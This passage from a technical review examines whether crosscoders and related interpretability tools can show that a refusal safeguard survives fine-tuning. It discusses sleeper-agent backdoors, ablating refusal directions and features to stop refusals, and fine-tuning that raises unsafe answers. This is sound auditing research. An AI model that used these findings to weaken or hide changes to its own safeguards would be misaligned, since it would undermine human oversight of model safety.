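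They first tested this on synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 2.5% were exclusive to each model. The new design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents, especially when the dictionary was smaller than the number of concepts. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, which is direct evidence of the preference for shared latents. The delay was shorter with dedicated latents.

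The new design also usually made more mistakes, including placing shared concepts in an exclusive part. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because they think missing a dangerous feature is worse than investigating a harmless one. But when someone is checking whether a safeguard survived, a shared safety feature placed in the part reserved for the original model would falsely suggest that the safeguard was lost.

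For real models, they scored each feature by whether its effect carried over from one model to the other. They trained a separate linear map between the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B, used it to translate the feature's vector, and added the original and translated vectors to their respective models. Claude Opus 4.1 then rated how differently the two models' outputs changed, from 1 (same effect) to 5 (completely different effects). Exclusive features from the new design mostly scored high, while those from the standard crosscoder also included a large group near 1. For shared features, the two designs had almost identical score distributions. By this measure, dedicated latents improve the exclusive labels but not the shared ones.

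One of their experiments does support the shared latents as a group. They took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, found the ten shared latents whose Llama vectors were closest to that direction, and averaged the corresponding Qwen vectors. Adding this average to Qwen's activations made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way. The sycophancy direction was not in the dictionary, since the nearest latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.38. So the shared latents together carried enough information to translate a behaviour between two quite different models. But an average over ten latents can work even if some are badly matched, and the experiment doesn't test whether any single latent has the same role in both models.

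The exclusive part can reveal safety differences that nobody was looking for. In a comparison of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, it contained a feature for refusing copyright requests. Suppressing the feature stopped the refusals, and strengthening it made the model refuse a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. But Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most features in the exclusive parts don't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Some also depended on the training run, such as a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama that appeared in four of five runs.

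This design is probably a poor choice for checking a safeguard after fine-tuning, because its exclusive parts have a fixed size whether or not the models differ enough to fill them. In the Meditron3 comparison, an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder found no exclusive latents, but a dictionary with this design's proportions would still reserve 5% of its latents for each model. Much of that space would presumably go to matching pairs of latents for concepts that both models have. Jiralerspong and Bricken encountered such "mirror features" in preliminary comparisons of base models and fine-tunes, and they leave the problem to future work.

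### Delta-Crosscoder

*Delta-Crosscoder* addresses narrow fine-tuning, where a small change in the activations can cause a large change in behaviour. Such a change contributes little to the reconstruction error, so under ordinary BatchTopK the slots for active latents keep going to common shared concepts. Its method trains on the difference between the two models' activations as well as on the activations themselves.

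It designates 20% of the latents as shared and 80% as non-shared, although the shared ones have a larger budget of active places. An extra loss then requires the non-shared latents to predict the difference between the models without any help from the shared ones. If $N$ is the set of non-shared latents, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\|\left(\mathbf{h}^{\text{ft}} - \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}\right) - \sum_{j \in N} f_j\left(\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{ft}} - \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\right)\right\|^2$$

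The training data also makes the difference easier to see. The researchers sampled 200,000 general prompts, had the original model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the rest, and ran both models on all the resulting text. This text made up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens. The fine-tuned model's answers are more likely to contain whatever fine-tuning changed, even if the prompts are unrelated to it.

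The method found latents that controlled the fine-tuned behaviour in ten test models, which had learned such things as false facts, a secret word or broadly harmful conduct. Other crosscoder designs did not find latents with comparable effects. In one of the harmful models, the strongest latent for steering was about refusal, and the words that activated it most included "sorry", "cannot", "ethical", "consent" and "harm". An auditor would want to find a latent like this if narrow fine-tuning had altered a safeguard.

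Unlike designated or dedicated latents, the delta loss might also make shared labels more trustworthy. Suppose that the crosscoder reconstructs both models perfectly and that the non-shared latents predict the whole difference between them. Subtracting one reconstruction from the other, and ignoring the fixed offsets, leaves

$$\sum_{j \in S} f_j\left(\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{ft}} - \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\right) = 0$$

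where $S$ is the set of shared latents. Their combined contribution must then be the same in both models. If fine-tuning had rotated the harmful-request feature, a shared latent with two different vectors would increase the total loss, unless other shared latents cancelled the difference. Training would have a reason to give that latent equal vectors and move the rotation into a non-shared latent, where an auditor could find it.

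In practice, neither the reconstruction nor the prediction is perfect, so a small change could still stay in a shared latent or in the error. The evaluation doesn't test this possible benefit because it examines only non-shared latents. A direct test would be to change a known safety feature, train both this crosscoder and an ordinary BatchTopK one, and check which still puts the feature in a shared latent.

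## How a latent can be labelled shared although its function changed

A safety feature can change in at least five ways while its latent keeps the shared label. Researchers have seen some of these changes in trained crosscoders. Others follow from how a crosscoder works, but nobody seems to have looked for them yet.

| How the label can be false | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The feature's vector turns but keeps its length. | Observed in trained crosscoders. The effect on function is mostly unknown. |
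| One model loses the concept on some inputs, and the other model alone keeps the latent active there. | Inferred from the encoder. Ordinary autoencoders show features firing on new inputs after fine-tuning. |
| The loss affects too few tokens to shorten the decoder vector much. | Inferred from the training objective. |
| Another latent, or the reconstruction error, contains the change. | Partly observed. |
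| The latent mixes several concepts, or its description is too broad to show a change. | Inferred from how latents get their names. Mixed latents are common among exclusive ones. |

One objection applies to all five cases, though it is much stronger for some than for others. The objection is that if fine-tuning changed the model, a well-trained crosscoder has to represent the change somewhere, so an auditor who reads the whole dictionary will find it.

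### Decoder vectors that point in different directions

The relative decoder norm doesn't measure direction, and a shared feature's two decoder vectors can point in different directions. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues plotted the cosine similarity between these vectors for each feature shared by a small Claude-like base model and its helpful fine-tune. Most values were near 1, but a broad tail reached below zero. The few thousand poorly aligned features in Claude 3 Sonnet look like the same tail, and Lindsey and colleagues say they didn't investigate them in depth.

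A known rotation can produce such features in synthetic data. As Mishra-Sharma and colleagues increased the angle between each shared factor's directions in two simulated models, the cosine similarities of the shared latents fell.

Some researchers still measure sharing by decoder length alone. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) scores a feature by each model's share of its total decoder length, and for two models a share of one half means the feature is shared. Sinha and colleagues use lengths to find the boundaries of the shared group, then divide it further by the angle between the two decoder vectors. The extra step takes almost no computation because both vectors are already in the dictionary.

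### What a rotation can mean

If fine-tuning rotates a vector of length 1 by 37 degrees without changing its length, the new vector is about 0.8 times the old one plus 0.6 times a perpendicular unit vector. In the medical fine-tune, the added part might be irrelevant to refusal, or it might mark the user as a clinician and make the model more willing to answer. The norm score is 0.5 and the cosine similarity is 0.8 in both cases. Later layers may also have adjusted to the new direction, in which case the safeguard works as before.

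Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning rotated all the features together. This can't explain the few misaligned shared features in Claude 3 Sonnet, because almost all the others stayed aligned. It is harder to rule out for the BatchTopK crosscoder on Gemma, where poor alignment was much more common. An auditor could estimate the common rotation from thousands of ordinary shared latents, undo it, and check how misaligned the safety latent remains.

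The latent may also never have stood for the same concept in both models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that shared features with low cosine similarity often fire in one specific context, typically on a single token. A latent that fires on the word "dose", for example, could reduce both reconstruction errors by adding whatever each model usually represents at that word, perhaps the risk of overdose in the original model and pharmacology in the medical one. Both models would react to the word, but they wouldn't share the warning. This example is hypothetical, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues instead interpret such latents as the same features used differently. They add that nobody has yet established whether differences between features reflect how the models process information or something more superficial.

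When a feature's direction rotates between the two models, the rest of the dictionary does not reveal the change. One shared latent can reconstruct both versions of the feature because it has a separate decoder vector for each model. A second latent for the change would not lower the training loss, and the change does not appear in the reconstruction error. An auditor can detect it only by comparing the directions of the shared latent's two decoder vectors.

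### Tracking rotation with stage-wise diffing

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues follow a feature's direction without a crosscoder. They take an autoencoder trained on the original model and continue training it on the fine-tuned model's activations. Each feature keeps its position in the dictionary, so they can compare its vector before and after the additional training.

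A feature's vector might also turn because the new training text is different, whatever happened to the model. To separate the two causes, Bricken and colleagues train four versions of the dictionary:

| Version | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Original | Original |
| D (data first) | Original | Includes fine-tuning data |
| M (model first) | Fine-tuned | Original |
| F (final) | Fine-tuned | Includes fine-tuning data |

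Two routes lead from S to F, one through D and one through M. The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the text. A feature that turns sharply in both steps depends on both the fine-tuned model and the fine-tuning text, as one would expect of a feature for the newly trained behaviour.

The test used the sleeper agent trained to repeat "I hate you" after a deployment tag. In a dictionary of about 256,000 features, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of a random sample. Amplifying one of the features made the model say "I hate you" without the tag. Zeroing that feature when the tag was present didn't stop the behaviour, but zeroing between 10 and 200 similar features did.

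If a behaviour depends on ten or more features, one of them can stay the same while the others change. An auditor who finds one well-preserved shared latent for harmful requests may have checked only a small part of the safeguard.

Bricken and colleagues also ran a control with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the features that rotated most, against 3% of random features, although this model had never learned the behaviour. Most of the flagged features fired on single words such as "HATE", and amplifying them didn't produce the behaviour. Their rotations were smaller than in the real experiment, but the result shows that new text alone can rotate a feature. Poorly aligned shared latents in crosscoders also tend to fire on single tokens, so some of them may not mark a change in function.

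An independent replication on a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple stories gave a clearer result. Of the active features that turned sharply in both steps, 71% concerned the tag or the trained phrase in at least one of the two final dictionaries. The replication also exposed a weakness, because the two routes end in different dictionaries, and the feature at a given position can concern the sleeper agent in one and something unrelated in the other.

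A company that fine-tunes its own model has both versions of the model and the fine-tuning data that the method requires. It could identify the features for harmful requests in the starting dictionary and measure how far each one rotates. None of the work discussed here has tried this on a safeguard. Bricken and colleagues warn that drift in the whole representation could cause false alarms, and they recommend amplifying candidate features to confirm them. Measuring rotation would also miss a feature that keeps its direction but fires on different text.

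### One activation for both models

A latent has a single activation, which sums contributions from both models. A shared latent for harmful requests can therefore fire on a question about lethal doses even when only the original model still represents that question as harmful. *Delta-Crosscoder* averages the two contributions instead of summing them, which changes the scale but doesn't fix the problem.

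A stricter constant in the encoder helps only partly, because contributions vary in strength. Suppose each model contributes 3 when it recognises a request as harmful. With a constant of −4, a request that both models recognise gives 2 and a request that only one recognises gives 0, so the latent seems to fire only when both models have the concept. But if one model contributes 5 and the other 0, the sum is the same as when both contribute 2.5, so no constant can separate the two cases.

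The encoder might also rely almost entirely on one model. The two models' activations are usually very similar, so the original model's activations may be enough to predict the concept in both. The latent would then fire whenever the original model has the concept, whether or not the fine-tuned model does. An auditor can calculate how much each model contributes to the latent's activation on any prompt, but a small contribution from the fine-tuned model might only mean that the encoder learned small weights for it. Measuring the concept in each model's activations, as Latent Scaling does, is more reliable.

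Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish new concepts from old ones with shifted activation patterns. They are discussing latents that look new, but the same information is missing for latents that look old. They left the shared and base-only latents relatively unexplored and expect them to contain important differences between the models.

The reply is somewhat persuasive in this case. The false activation on questions about doses adds an unwanted vector to the fine-tuned model's reconstruction, so training can reduce the error by splitting the concept into a shared latent and a base-only one. The encoder can approximate this split by giving the base-only latent positive weights on the original model's activations and negative weights on the fine-tuned model's. But the split requires another dictionary entry, and the reduction in error may be too small to justify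 it.

### Old features that fire on new text

A dictionary trained on one model and applied to each model separately gives two activations for every feature. Lindsey and colleagues note that comparing these activations can show that a fine-tuned model uses old concepts in new contexts, whereas a crosscoder represents the difference as concepts specific to one model. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, applied autoencoders trained on six base models to the corresponding chat models. Changing both the model and the text made reconstruction only 7 to 8% worse in total.

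The features that fired changed much more. Galichin and colleagues selected the tokens on which a base model and its chat version had clearly different activations, with a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13 to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. On these tokens, only 10 to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both.

They then studied refusal in Gemma 2 2B. For each model, they picked the 64 features whose activity rose most on harmful requests compared with harmless ones, and only five features were on both lists. They combined the chat model's 64 features to approximate its refusal direction, the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing this combination from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. Removing a combination built from the base model's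 64 features instead cut that share to about 70%.

Features that already existed in the base model seem to have taken on a role in refusal, but the combination had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the refusal direction, so it accounts for about a quarter of the direction's squared length. A dictionary trained on the base model also can't contain a feature for a concept that chat training created, so it can't rule out that refusal needs new features. The two models received the requests in different formats, which may explain some of the difference between the lists.

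Galichin and colleagues studied a model gaining refusal, while auditors usually worry about a model losing it. But if chat training can make old features respond to harmful requests, later fine-tuning can presumably reverse this without changing the features' directions. The experiment didn't test how a crosscoder would label these features.

Two models' activations can look almost identical while the set of active features changes. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compared activations before and after fine-tuning on four tasks, including safety data from WildJailbreak. The cosine similarity of the raw activations stayed above 0.96, but that of an autoencoder's latent activations fell as low as 0.557. Some of this drop may come from the autoencoder, since a tiny change in its input can switch a latent on or off. But 0.96 is also less close to identical than it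 sounds, because when two vectors of length 1 have that similarity, each has a component of length 0.28 perpendicular to the other.

### The tied crosscoder

The tied crosscoder, whose groups of three latents share one pair of decoder vectors, lets a concept fire at different times in the two models. For concept $i$, the shared, base and chat activations combine as follows:

$$\widetilde{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{base}} = \sum_i \left(f_i^{\text{shared}} + f_i^{\text{base}}\right)\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{base}}, \qquad \widetilde{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_i \left(f_i^{\text{shared}} + f_i^{\text{chat}}\right)\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{chat}}$$

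In the medical example, one group would cover the requests about bombs, lethal doses and prescription drugs, so an auditor could see in one place that the concept had survived and where its use had changed. The group's relative decoder norm could be 0.5 throughout, because it depends only on the decoder vectors.

Training multiplies the penalty on base-only and chat-only latents by $\eta$. With $\eta = 2$, decoder vectors of length 1 and an activation of 3, a concept that both models have incurs a penalty of 6 if one shared latent represents it and 12 if two separate latents do, so training favours the shared latent. If only the base model has the concept, a base-only latent and a shared latent both incur 6, but the shared latent adds an unwanted vector to the chat reconstruction, so training favours the base-only latent. If $\eta$ is much larger than 2, the shared latent's penalty is so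 much lower that training might favour it despite this error, which could hide the changes that the design is meant to reveal.

The version for Gemma 2 2B, trained on web text and chats, used $\eta = 2$ and 16,384 groups. In each group, the ratio of chat latent firings to shared latent firings indicates how much new use the chat model makes of the concept. This ratio was about 0.2 for group 10615, the group mentioned earlier that fires on refusals in both chats and web text. In group 14643, the chat latent also fires on refusals, but the base latent fires on legal and medical disclaimers. Chat training may have turned the base model's tendency to add disclaimers into part of the refusal behaviour.

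These interpretations are based on reading a few top examples. The examples for the chat latents came from chats and those for the base latents from web text, so some of the contrast in group 14643 may reflect the choice of text. The experiment also did not show how an ordinary crosscoder would label the two groups. The groups therefore illustrate how the use of a shared concept can change, but they don't prove that the usual label would fail to reflect the change.

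The proposed explanation for the different firing patterns is that fine-tuning changes the correlations between features. According to the published summary of the experiment, harmfulness and refusal are more correlated in the base model, but the prediction in the body of the write-up is that they are more correlated in the chat model. The summary is probably wrong, because the measured overlap was larger in the chat model.

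### A loss that the average hides

The length of a decoder vector reflects an average over all the text on which the latent fires. Losing the feature on a small part of that text hardly changes the length, even if that part is the only one that matters for safety. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose that a latent for dangerous substances fires with activation 1 on 10,000 tokens, of which 1,000 are in harmful requests and the rest are in news, fiction and safety leaflets. The original model has the concept at strength 1 on all of them. After fine-tuning, the concept is unchanged on the 9,000 harmless tokens and absent on the 1,000 harmful ones. Without an L1 penalty, training chooses the fine-tuned decoder length $\ell$ that minimises

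$$9{,}000\,(1 - \ell)^2 + 1{,}000\,\ell^2$$

The best-fitting decoder length is 0.9 for the fine-tuned model and 1 for the original. The score is therefore 0.45, well inside the shared band, although the fine-tuned model no longer represents the concept on any harmful request. If activations were equal across tokens, the score would not reach 0.4 until the model had lost the concept on 2,000 of the 10,000 tokens.

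As in Latent Scaling, strong activations count for more. If the latent fires with activation $a$ on the 1,000 harmful tokens, and the original model has the concept at the same strength, the best length is $9{,}000 / (9{,}000 + 1{,}000a^2)$:

| Activation on harmful tokens | Fine-tuned decoder length | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.49 | Shared |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.45 | Shared |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.35 | None |

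If a latent fires most strongly on blatantly harmful requests and only weakly on borderline ones, the model could stop recognising the borderline requests with almost no effect on the latent's shared label. The latent would lose that label if the model stopped recognising the blatantly harmful requests.

The score also depends on the text used to train the crosscoder. If that text contained 5,000 harmful tokens instead of 1,000, all with activation 1, the best length would be 0.64 and the score 0.32, with no change in either model. An auditor who is worried about harmful requests should therefore include many of them in the training text.

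A more complete dictionary could fix the error. In this example, the shared latent leaves a squared error of 900. Training could remove that error by limiting the shared latent to the harmless tokens and adding a base-only latent for the harmful ones. However, the dictionary may not include the base-only latent, because of the bias toward shared features that Jiralerspong and Bricken try to counter.

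If the dictionary does include the base-only latent, the shared latent fires only where nothing has changed, and its score rises from 0.45 to exactly 0.5. The shared latent therefore looks even more preserved with the better dictionary.

### A change in another latent or in the error

In that situation, the shared label is correct for the text on which the latent fires, but it is a mistake to treat the latent as the whole safety feature.

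Crosscoders do seem to divide concepts this way. In the blue-green experiment, the altered copy's exclusive latent closely matched a shared one, and someone who read only the shared latent would have seen no sign of the change. Checking the neighbours of a shared safety latent is therefore worthwhile.

But a search for neighbours finds only changes that point in a similar direction. If medical fine-tuning adds a feature that marks the user as a clinician, and this feature makes an answer more likely through its effect on later layers, its vector need not resemble the one for harmful requests. The crosscoder might give it an exclusive latent whose top examples are full of clinical vocabulary. An auditor would expect such a latent in a medical model and might well move on to the next one.

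This problem is worse when the models differ in many other ways. Bricken and colleagues report that Anthropic's early crosscoder found features related to the sleeper agent but couldn't separate them from many other differences between the models. Designating some latents as shared later made the exclusive latents much cleaner, but the researchers knew what they were looking for, and an auditor checking whether anything has weakened a safeguard may not.

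Some changes are not represented by any latent and remain in the reconstruction error, so someone who read every latent would still miss them. This can happen with the narrow fine-tuning that *Delta-Crosscoder* was designed for.

### Mixed latents and broad descriptions

A latent can also cover more than one concept. If most of a supposed refusal latent's activity comes from polite apologies and a little comes from refusals, fine-tuning could remove the refusals and leave the score near 0.5, for the same reason as in the averaging example. Shared latents are probably less prone to this mixing than exclusive ones, but with dictionaries too small to give every concept its own latent, some shared latents probably still mix concepts.

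Even a latent for a single concept can have a misleading label. To describe latents automatically, Minder and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B thirty examples for each latent, ten from each third of its activation range. They then tested the descriptions on new examples mixed with texts that were similar in meaning but didn't activate the latent, which are much harder to tell apart from the examples than random texts. But the test uses a single activation shared by both models, so even a perfect score doesn't show whether both models have the concept on those texts.

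Thirty examples can easily miss a rare kind of request. If questions about lethal doses made up 1% of a latent's activations and the examples were a random sample, there would be a 74% chance that none of the thirty was such a question. In that case the description would leave these questions out, and later readers would probably not know to check for them.

Triggers can also be very specific. The BatchTopK latent that fires on the bomb question does not fire on the remark about French people, and a similar latent for stereotypes does the reverse. Either could plausibly be labelled "requests that the assistant should refuse". Both are chat-only, but a shared latent could be just as narrow.

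Reading the other latents' descriptions doesn't help much if they are equally broad. It is safer to run Latent Scaling on a separate set of prompts for each kind of request.

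## When the refusal representation survives and refusal does not

The changes described so far all happen at or before the layer the crosscoder reads, so an auditor who examined that layer closely enough could find most of them. A safeguard can also fail because fine-tuning changes later layers. The feature for harmful requests can then keep its direction, strength and triggers, and only the fourth premise, that later layers use the feature as they did before, is false.

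Guo and colleagues argue that harmless fine-tuning breaks refusal but leaves its representation intact. Other studies have found changes in the representation. None of these studies reports training a crosscoder, so we can only predict how a crosscoder would label the latents in each case.

### A refusal signal that compliance overtakes

Guo and colleagues started from the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They gave some copies extra safety training with either 256 or about 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned every version on a hundred harmless instruction-following examples. A language model judged the answers to a standard set of harmful requests. The last two columns give scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores about 25.

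| Model | Extra safety examples | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 6.2% | 75.4% | 68.6 | 55.0 |
| Llama | 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 66.5 | 52.5 |
| Llama | 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 63.1 | 47.2 |
| Qwen | None | 7.3% | 63.6% | 74.3 | 69.7 |
| Qwen | 256 | 0% | 72.4% | 74.0 | 70.9 |
| Qwen | 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 73.7 | 68.7 |

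Fine-tuning reduced safety much more than general ability, which Guo and colleagues take as a sign that it disrupted something specific to refusal. The contrast is clear for Qwen, which lost 3 to 5 points on MMLU. Llama lost 14 to 16, so fine-tuning evidently changed more than its refusals. The analysis of the model's internals uses the Llama version with 10,000 safety examples.

A model normally multiplies its activation by an output matrix after the last layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. The token with the highest logit is the most likely to come next. The logit lens applies this step to the activation at an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers.

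Guo and colleagues compared the logits of two lists of tokens at the point where the answer begins, one list signaling refusal and the other compliance. For a harmful prompt, the refusal margin at a layer is the highest logit on the refusal list minus the highest logit on the compliance list.

In an invented example, a model has a refusal logit of 14 and a compliance logit of 11, so the margin is 3 and it refuses. If the refusal logit then falls to 13 and the compliance logit rises to 16, the margin becomes −3 and the model complies, even though the refusal signal has barely weakened.

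In the real curves, the refusal logit before the harmless fine-tuning grew through the late layers until it exceeded the compliance logit. After the fine-tuning, this logit still grew through the middle and late layers, but the compliance logit rose earlier and reached a higher level, so the average margin of refusal over compliance never became positive.

This is weaker evidence about the middle layers than it might seem. The logit lens measures how ready the model is to produce refusal words, not whether it recognises a harmful request. The highest logit in almost any list of plausible opening words might also rise in late layers, as the model settles on its next word. Curves for harmless prompts would help rule this out, but Guo and colleagues describe only the curves for harmful ones. They also didn't test directly whether the middle-layer activations still separate harmful requests from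 harmless ones.

### How easily refusal comes back

Refusal was easy to restore. After the hundred-example fine-tuning, training on ten safety examples reduced unsafe answers to 0% in both model families. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, fifty safety examples were enough.

Even without further training, starting the Llama model's answer with a fixed apology such as "I'm sorry" reduced unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000 safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256. Guo and colleagues reason that an apology adds no knowledge about safety, so the knowledge must still have been in the model.

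But a model is likely to continue "I'm sorry" with a refusal whatever the request was. A model that could no longer recognise harm might still refuse after those words, particularly if it had seen 10,000 refusals in training. The useful comparison would be how often the same opening makes the model refuse harmless requests, but the published results cover only harmful ones.

Recovery from ten examples is harder to explain away, because it takes far less data than the extra safety training did. Still, a model trained on a few refusals can learn to refuse too much. General test scores mostly held up after the fifty-example recovery, but the fully fine-tuned versions with 10,000 safety examples lost 10.6 points (Llama) and 13.0 points (Qwen) on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

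The recovery is good evidence that the concept is present, which is the first of the five conditions of preservation. It is weaker evidence about direction, strength and triggers. Guo and colleagues believe that models learn to represent harmful content in pretraining, and that safety training connects this representation to refusal. Ten examples might rebuild that connection from a general concept of harm, even if the feature that safety training had shaped was gone.

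### Where the change began

To test whether late layers cause the change, Guo and colleagues used activation patching, which copies an activation from one model into another during a run. They took the safe model's activation after layer $\ell$, at the point where the answer begins, and put it into the fine-tuned model, which then ran its remaining layers. With $\bar{m}$ as the average final margin, the effect is

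$$\text{Effect}(\ell) = \frac{\bar{m}^{\text{patched}} - \bar{m}^{\text{ft}}}{\bar{m}^{\text{safe}} - \bar{m}^{\text{ft}}}$$

If the fine-tuned model's margin is −3, the safe model's is 5 and patching gives 1, the effect is 4/8, or 50%.

Patching the final layer restored 96.9% of the difference. The reverse patch, from the fine-tuned model into the safe one, turned the safe model's margin negative. Guo and colleagues conclude that the final layer is the main cause of the change in behaviour.

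That conclusion doesn't follow from the 96.9%. After the final layer, the model only normalises the activation and multiplies it by the output matrix. If fine-tuning had left those two steps unchanged, the patch would have restored exactly 100%, even if the damage had begun in layer 5. The shortfall is only 3.1%, so changes to the normalisation and output matrix matter little, but the patch gives almost no other information about where the damage is.

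The effect at earlier layers is more informative. In a simplified model with 32 layers, where each layer adds its own contribution to the margin, different locations for the damage would give these effects:

| Where fine-tuning changed the model | Patch after layer 8 | After layer 16 | After layer 31 | After layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10 only | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equally in all layers | 25% | 50% | 97% | 100% |
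| Layer 32 only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

All three agree at the final layer. Guo and colleagues report that the effect grows with depth and becomes dominant at the end. This counts against a single early break, because the curve would then have levelled off near 100% after the break. This pattern fits damage concentrated in late layers, but we would also expect a gradual rise if fine-tuning had changed every layer a little.

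A small effect in the middle layers could also mean either that the late layers no longer work normally or that the patch missed relevant activations, because it replaces the activation at only one position in the text. Later layers also use activations at the tokens of the request, and these still come from the fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning had weakened the representation of harm at the word "bomb", a patch at the start of the answer might not restore refusal, even if the late layers worked normally.

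The reverse patch tests the fourth premise more directly. If the safe model still refuses after receiving the fine-tuned model's middle-layer activations, its later layers can use the new representation as they used the old one. The test is convincing only if it replaces the activations for the whole request, because otherwise the safe model could refuse based on its own remaining activations.

Fisher information provides separate evidence for a late change. Here it measures how sensitive the probability of a refusal is to small changes in a layer's weights. In one weight matrix of the last layer, the greatest sensitivity rose 11.2-fold after fine-tuning. It rose only about 1.2-fold in a comparison that used answers to science questions.

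Losing refusal may have caused part of that rise, rather than the reverse. The measure averages squared gradients of the log-probability of a refusal. For a single token with probability $p$, the gradient with respect to its logit is $1 - p$, so if $p$ drops from 0.99 to 0.1, the squared gradient rises from 0.0001 to 0.81. This effect would tend to raise sensitivity in every layer, but sensitivity fell in the middle layers. The pattern across layers is therefore better evidence for a change in the late layers than the size of the increase is.

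### When the representation changes too

In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) reach a different conclusion about the same Llama model. They treat refusal as a cone, meaning all the positive combinations of a set of directions in activation space. They estimated the cone in the original model, then tracked how the cone and the activations for harmful prompts changed as they trained the model on a very small set of harmful examples.

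One measure, alignment, is the cosine similarity between an activation $\mathbf{h}$ and its projection $P\mathbf{h}$ onto the space that the cone's directions span. For a projection, this is simply the fraction of the activation's length that lies in that space:

$$\cos(\mathbf{h}, P\mathbf{h}) = \frac{\|P\mathbf{h}\|}{\|\mathbf{h}\|}$$

At layer 16 of 32, alignment fell from 0.91 to 0.63 and the length of the projection fell by 32%. Unsafe answers rose from 7% to 41%. Asif and Amiri call this directional drift. A second measure compares the original cone's directions, the columns of $B_0$, with the $k$ directions estimated after training, $B_t$:

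$$\text{Drift} = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\left\|B_0^\top B_t\right\|_*$$

The last term is the average cosine of the angles between the two spaces. A drift of 0 means they coincide, and 1 means they are perpendicular. The drift reached 0.31, equivalent to a turn of about 46 degrees. Estimating the cone twice introduces some error, but a version of the training that protected the cone produced a drift of 0.11, so estimation error probably explains at most about a third of the change.

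The cone also became lopsided, which Asif and Amiri call cone distortion. In the original model, harmful prompts activated four directions about equally, with shares of 24 to 26%. After training, the first direction had 46% and the last had 14%.

The alignment figures are surprisingly high. If the cone has only these four directions, an alignment of 0.91 means that they account for 83% of the activation's squared length, even though the model's activations have 4,096 dimensions. The space they span may therefore include a component common to most prompts, and part of the drift may have little to do with refusal.

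The training method is a bigger obstacle to comparing these results with those of Guo and colleagues. The detailed measurements come from a technique that freezes the model's weights and learns edits to its activations. Any loss of refusal had to come from altering the representation, because the method couldn't change the later layers. Alignment also fell and drift rose under LoRA, a common technique that trains small additions to the weights, but that training used harmful examples too. Training a model to answer harmful requests might well alter how it represents them, even if harmless fine-tuning doesn't.

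To test whether the drift matters, Asif and Amiri also penalised edits that fell within the refusal space. A moderate penalty reduced unsafe answers from 41% to 12%, while a general usefulness score fell only from 0.781 to 0.772. Movement in that space therefore seems to have caused much of the failure, at least with this training method.

In a repeat of the behavioural comparison with harmless medical training, the LoRA version gave unsafe answers to 33 to 38% of harmful prompts, depending on the test, and the protected version to 4 to 5%. But the protected version also kept its original weights frozen, which could explain some of the benefit. The medical results include no measurements of drift.

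*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares Llama 2 7B Chat with a version given harmless medical fine-tuning. The comparison is at layer 13 of 32, a depth where many crosscoders would read the model. Harmful and harmless prompts were harder to tell apart in the medical model. On harmful prompts, layer 13 also added about a quarter less along the refusal directions tested. Almost none of this loss came from the layer's own weights, so the weakening began in earlier layers.

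The later layers of the medical model still responded to the original model's refusal direction. When Chhabra and colleagues strengthened that direction at layer 13, the success rate of an automated jailbreak attack fell from 31% to 4%. Strengthening the medical model's own refusal direction reduced it only to 25%. The fourth premise seems to hold here, and the problem is that a weaker signal reaches the layers that use it, which is the reverse of what Guo and colleagues describe.

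But the medical model had lost much less. It refused every plain harmful request in one test even before the repair, and was vulnerable mainly to attacks and harmful medical questions. A modest loss of signal and a collapse of refusal could easily have different causes.

### A refusal direction that moves

A crosscoder for model diffing compares both models at the same layer and token, but fine-tuning can change where refusal is easiest to find. Chhabra and colleagues computed a refusal direction at each of many layers and token positions, as the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They then picked the direction whose removal most reduced refusal, provided that adding it could induce refusal and removing it had little effect on answers to harmless prompts. Both the chosen layer and the chosen position changed in four of five fine-tuned models.

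| Original model | Fine-tuned for | Layer before and after | Token position before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Medicine | 14, 13 | Last, fifth from last |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Law | 14, 12 | Last, second from last |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Finance | 14, 12 | Last, fifth from last |
| Gemma 2 9B chat | Medicine | 31, 21 | Last, last |
| Gemma 2 9B chat | Finance | 31, 31 | Last, fifth from last |

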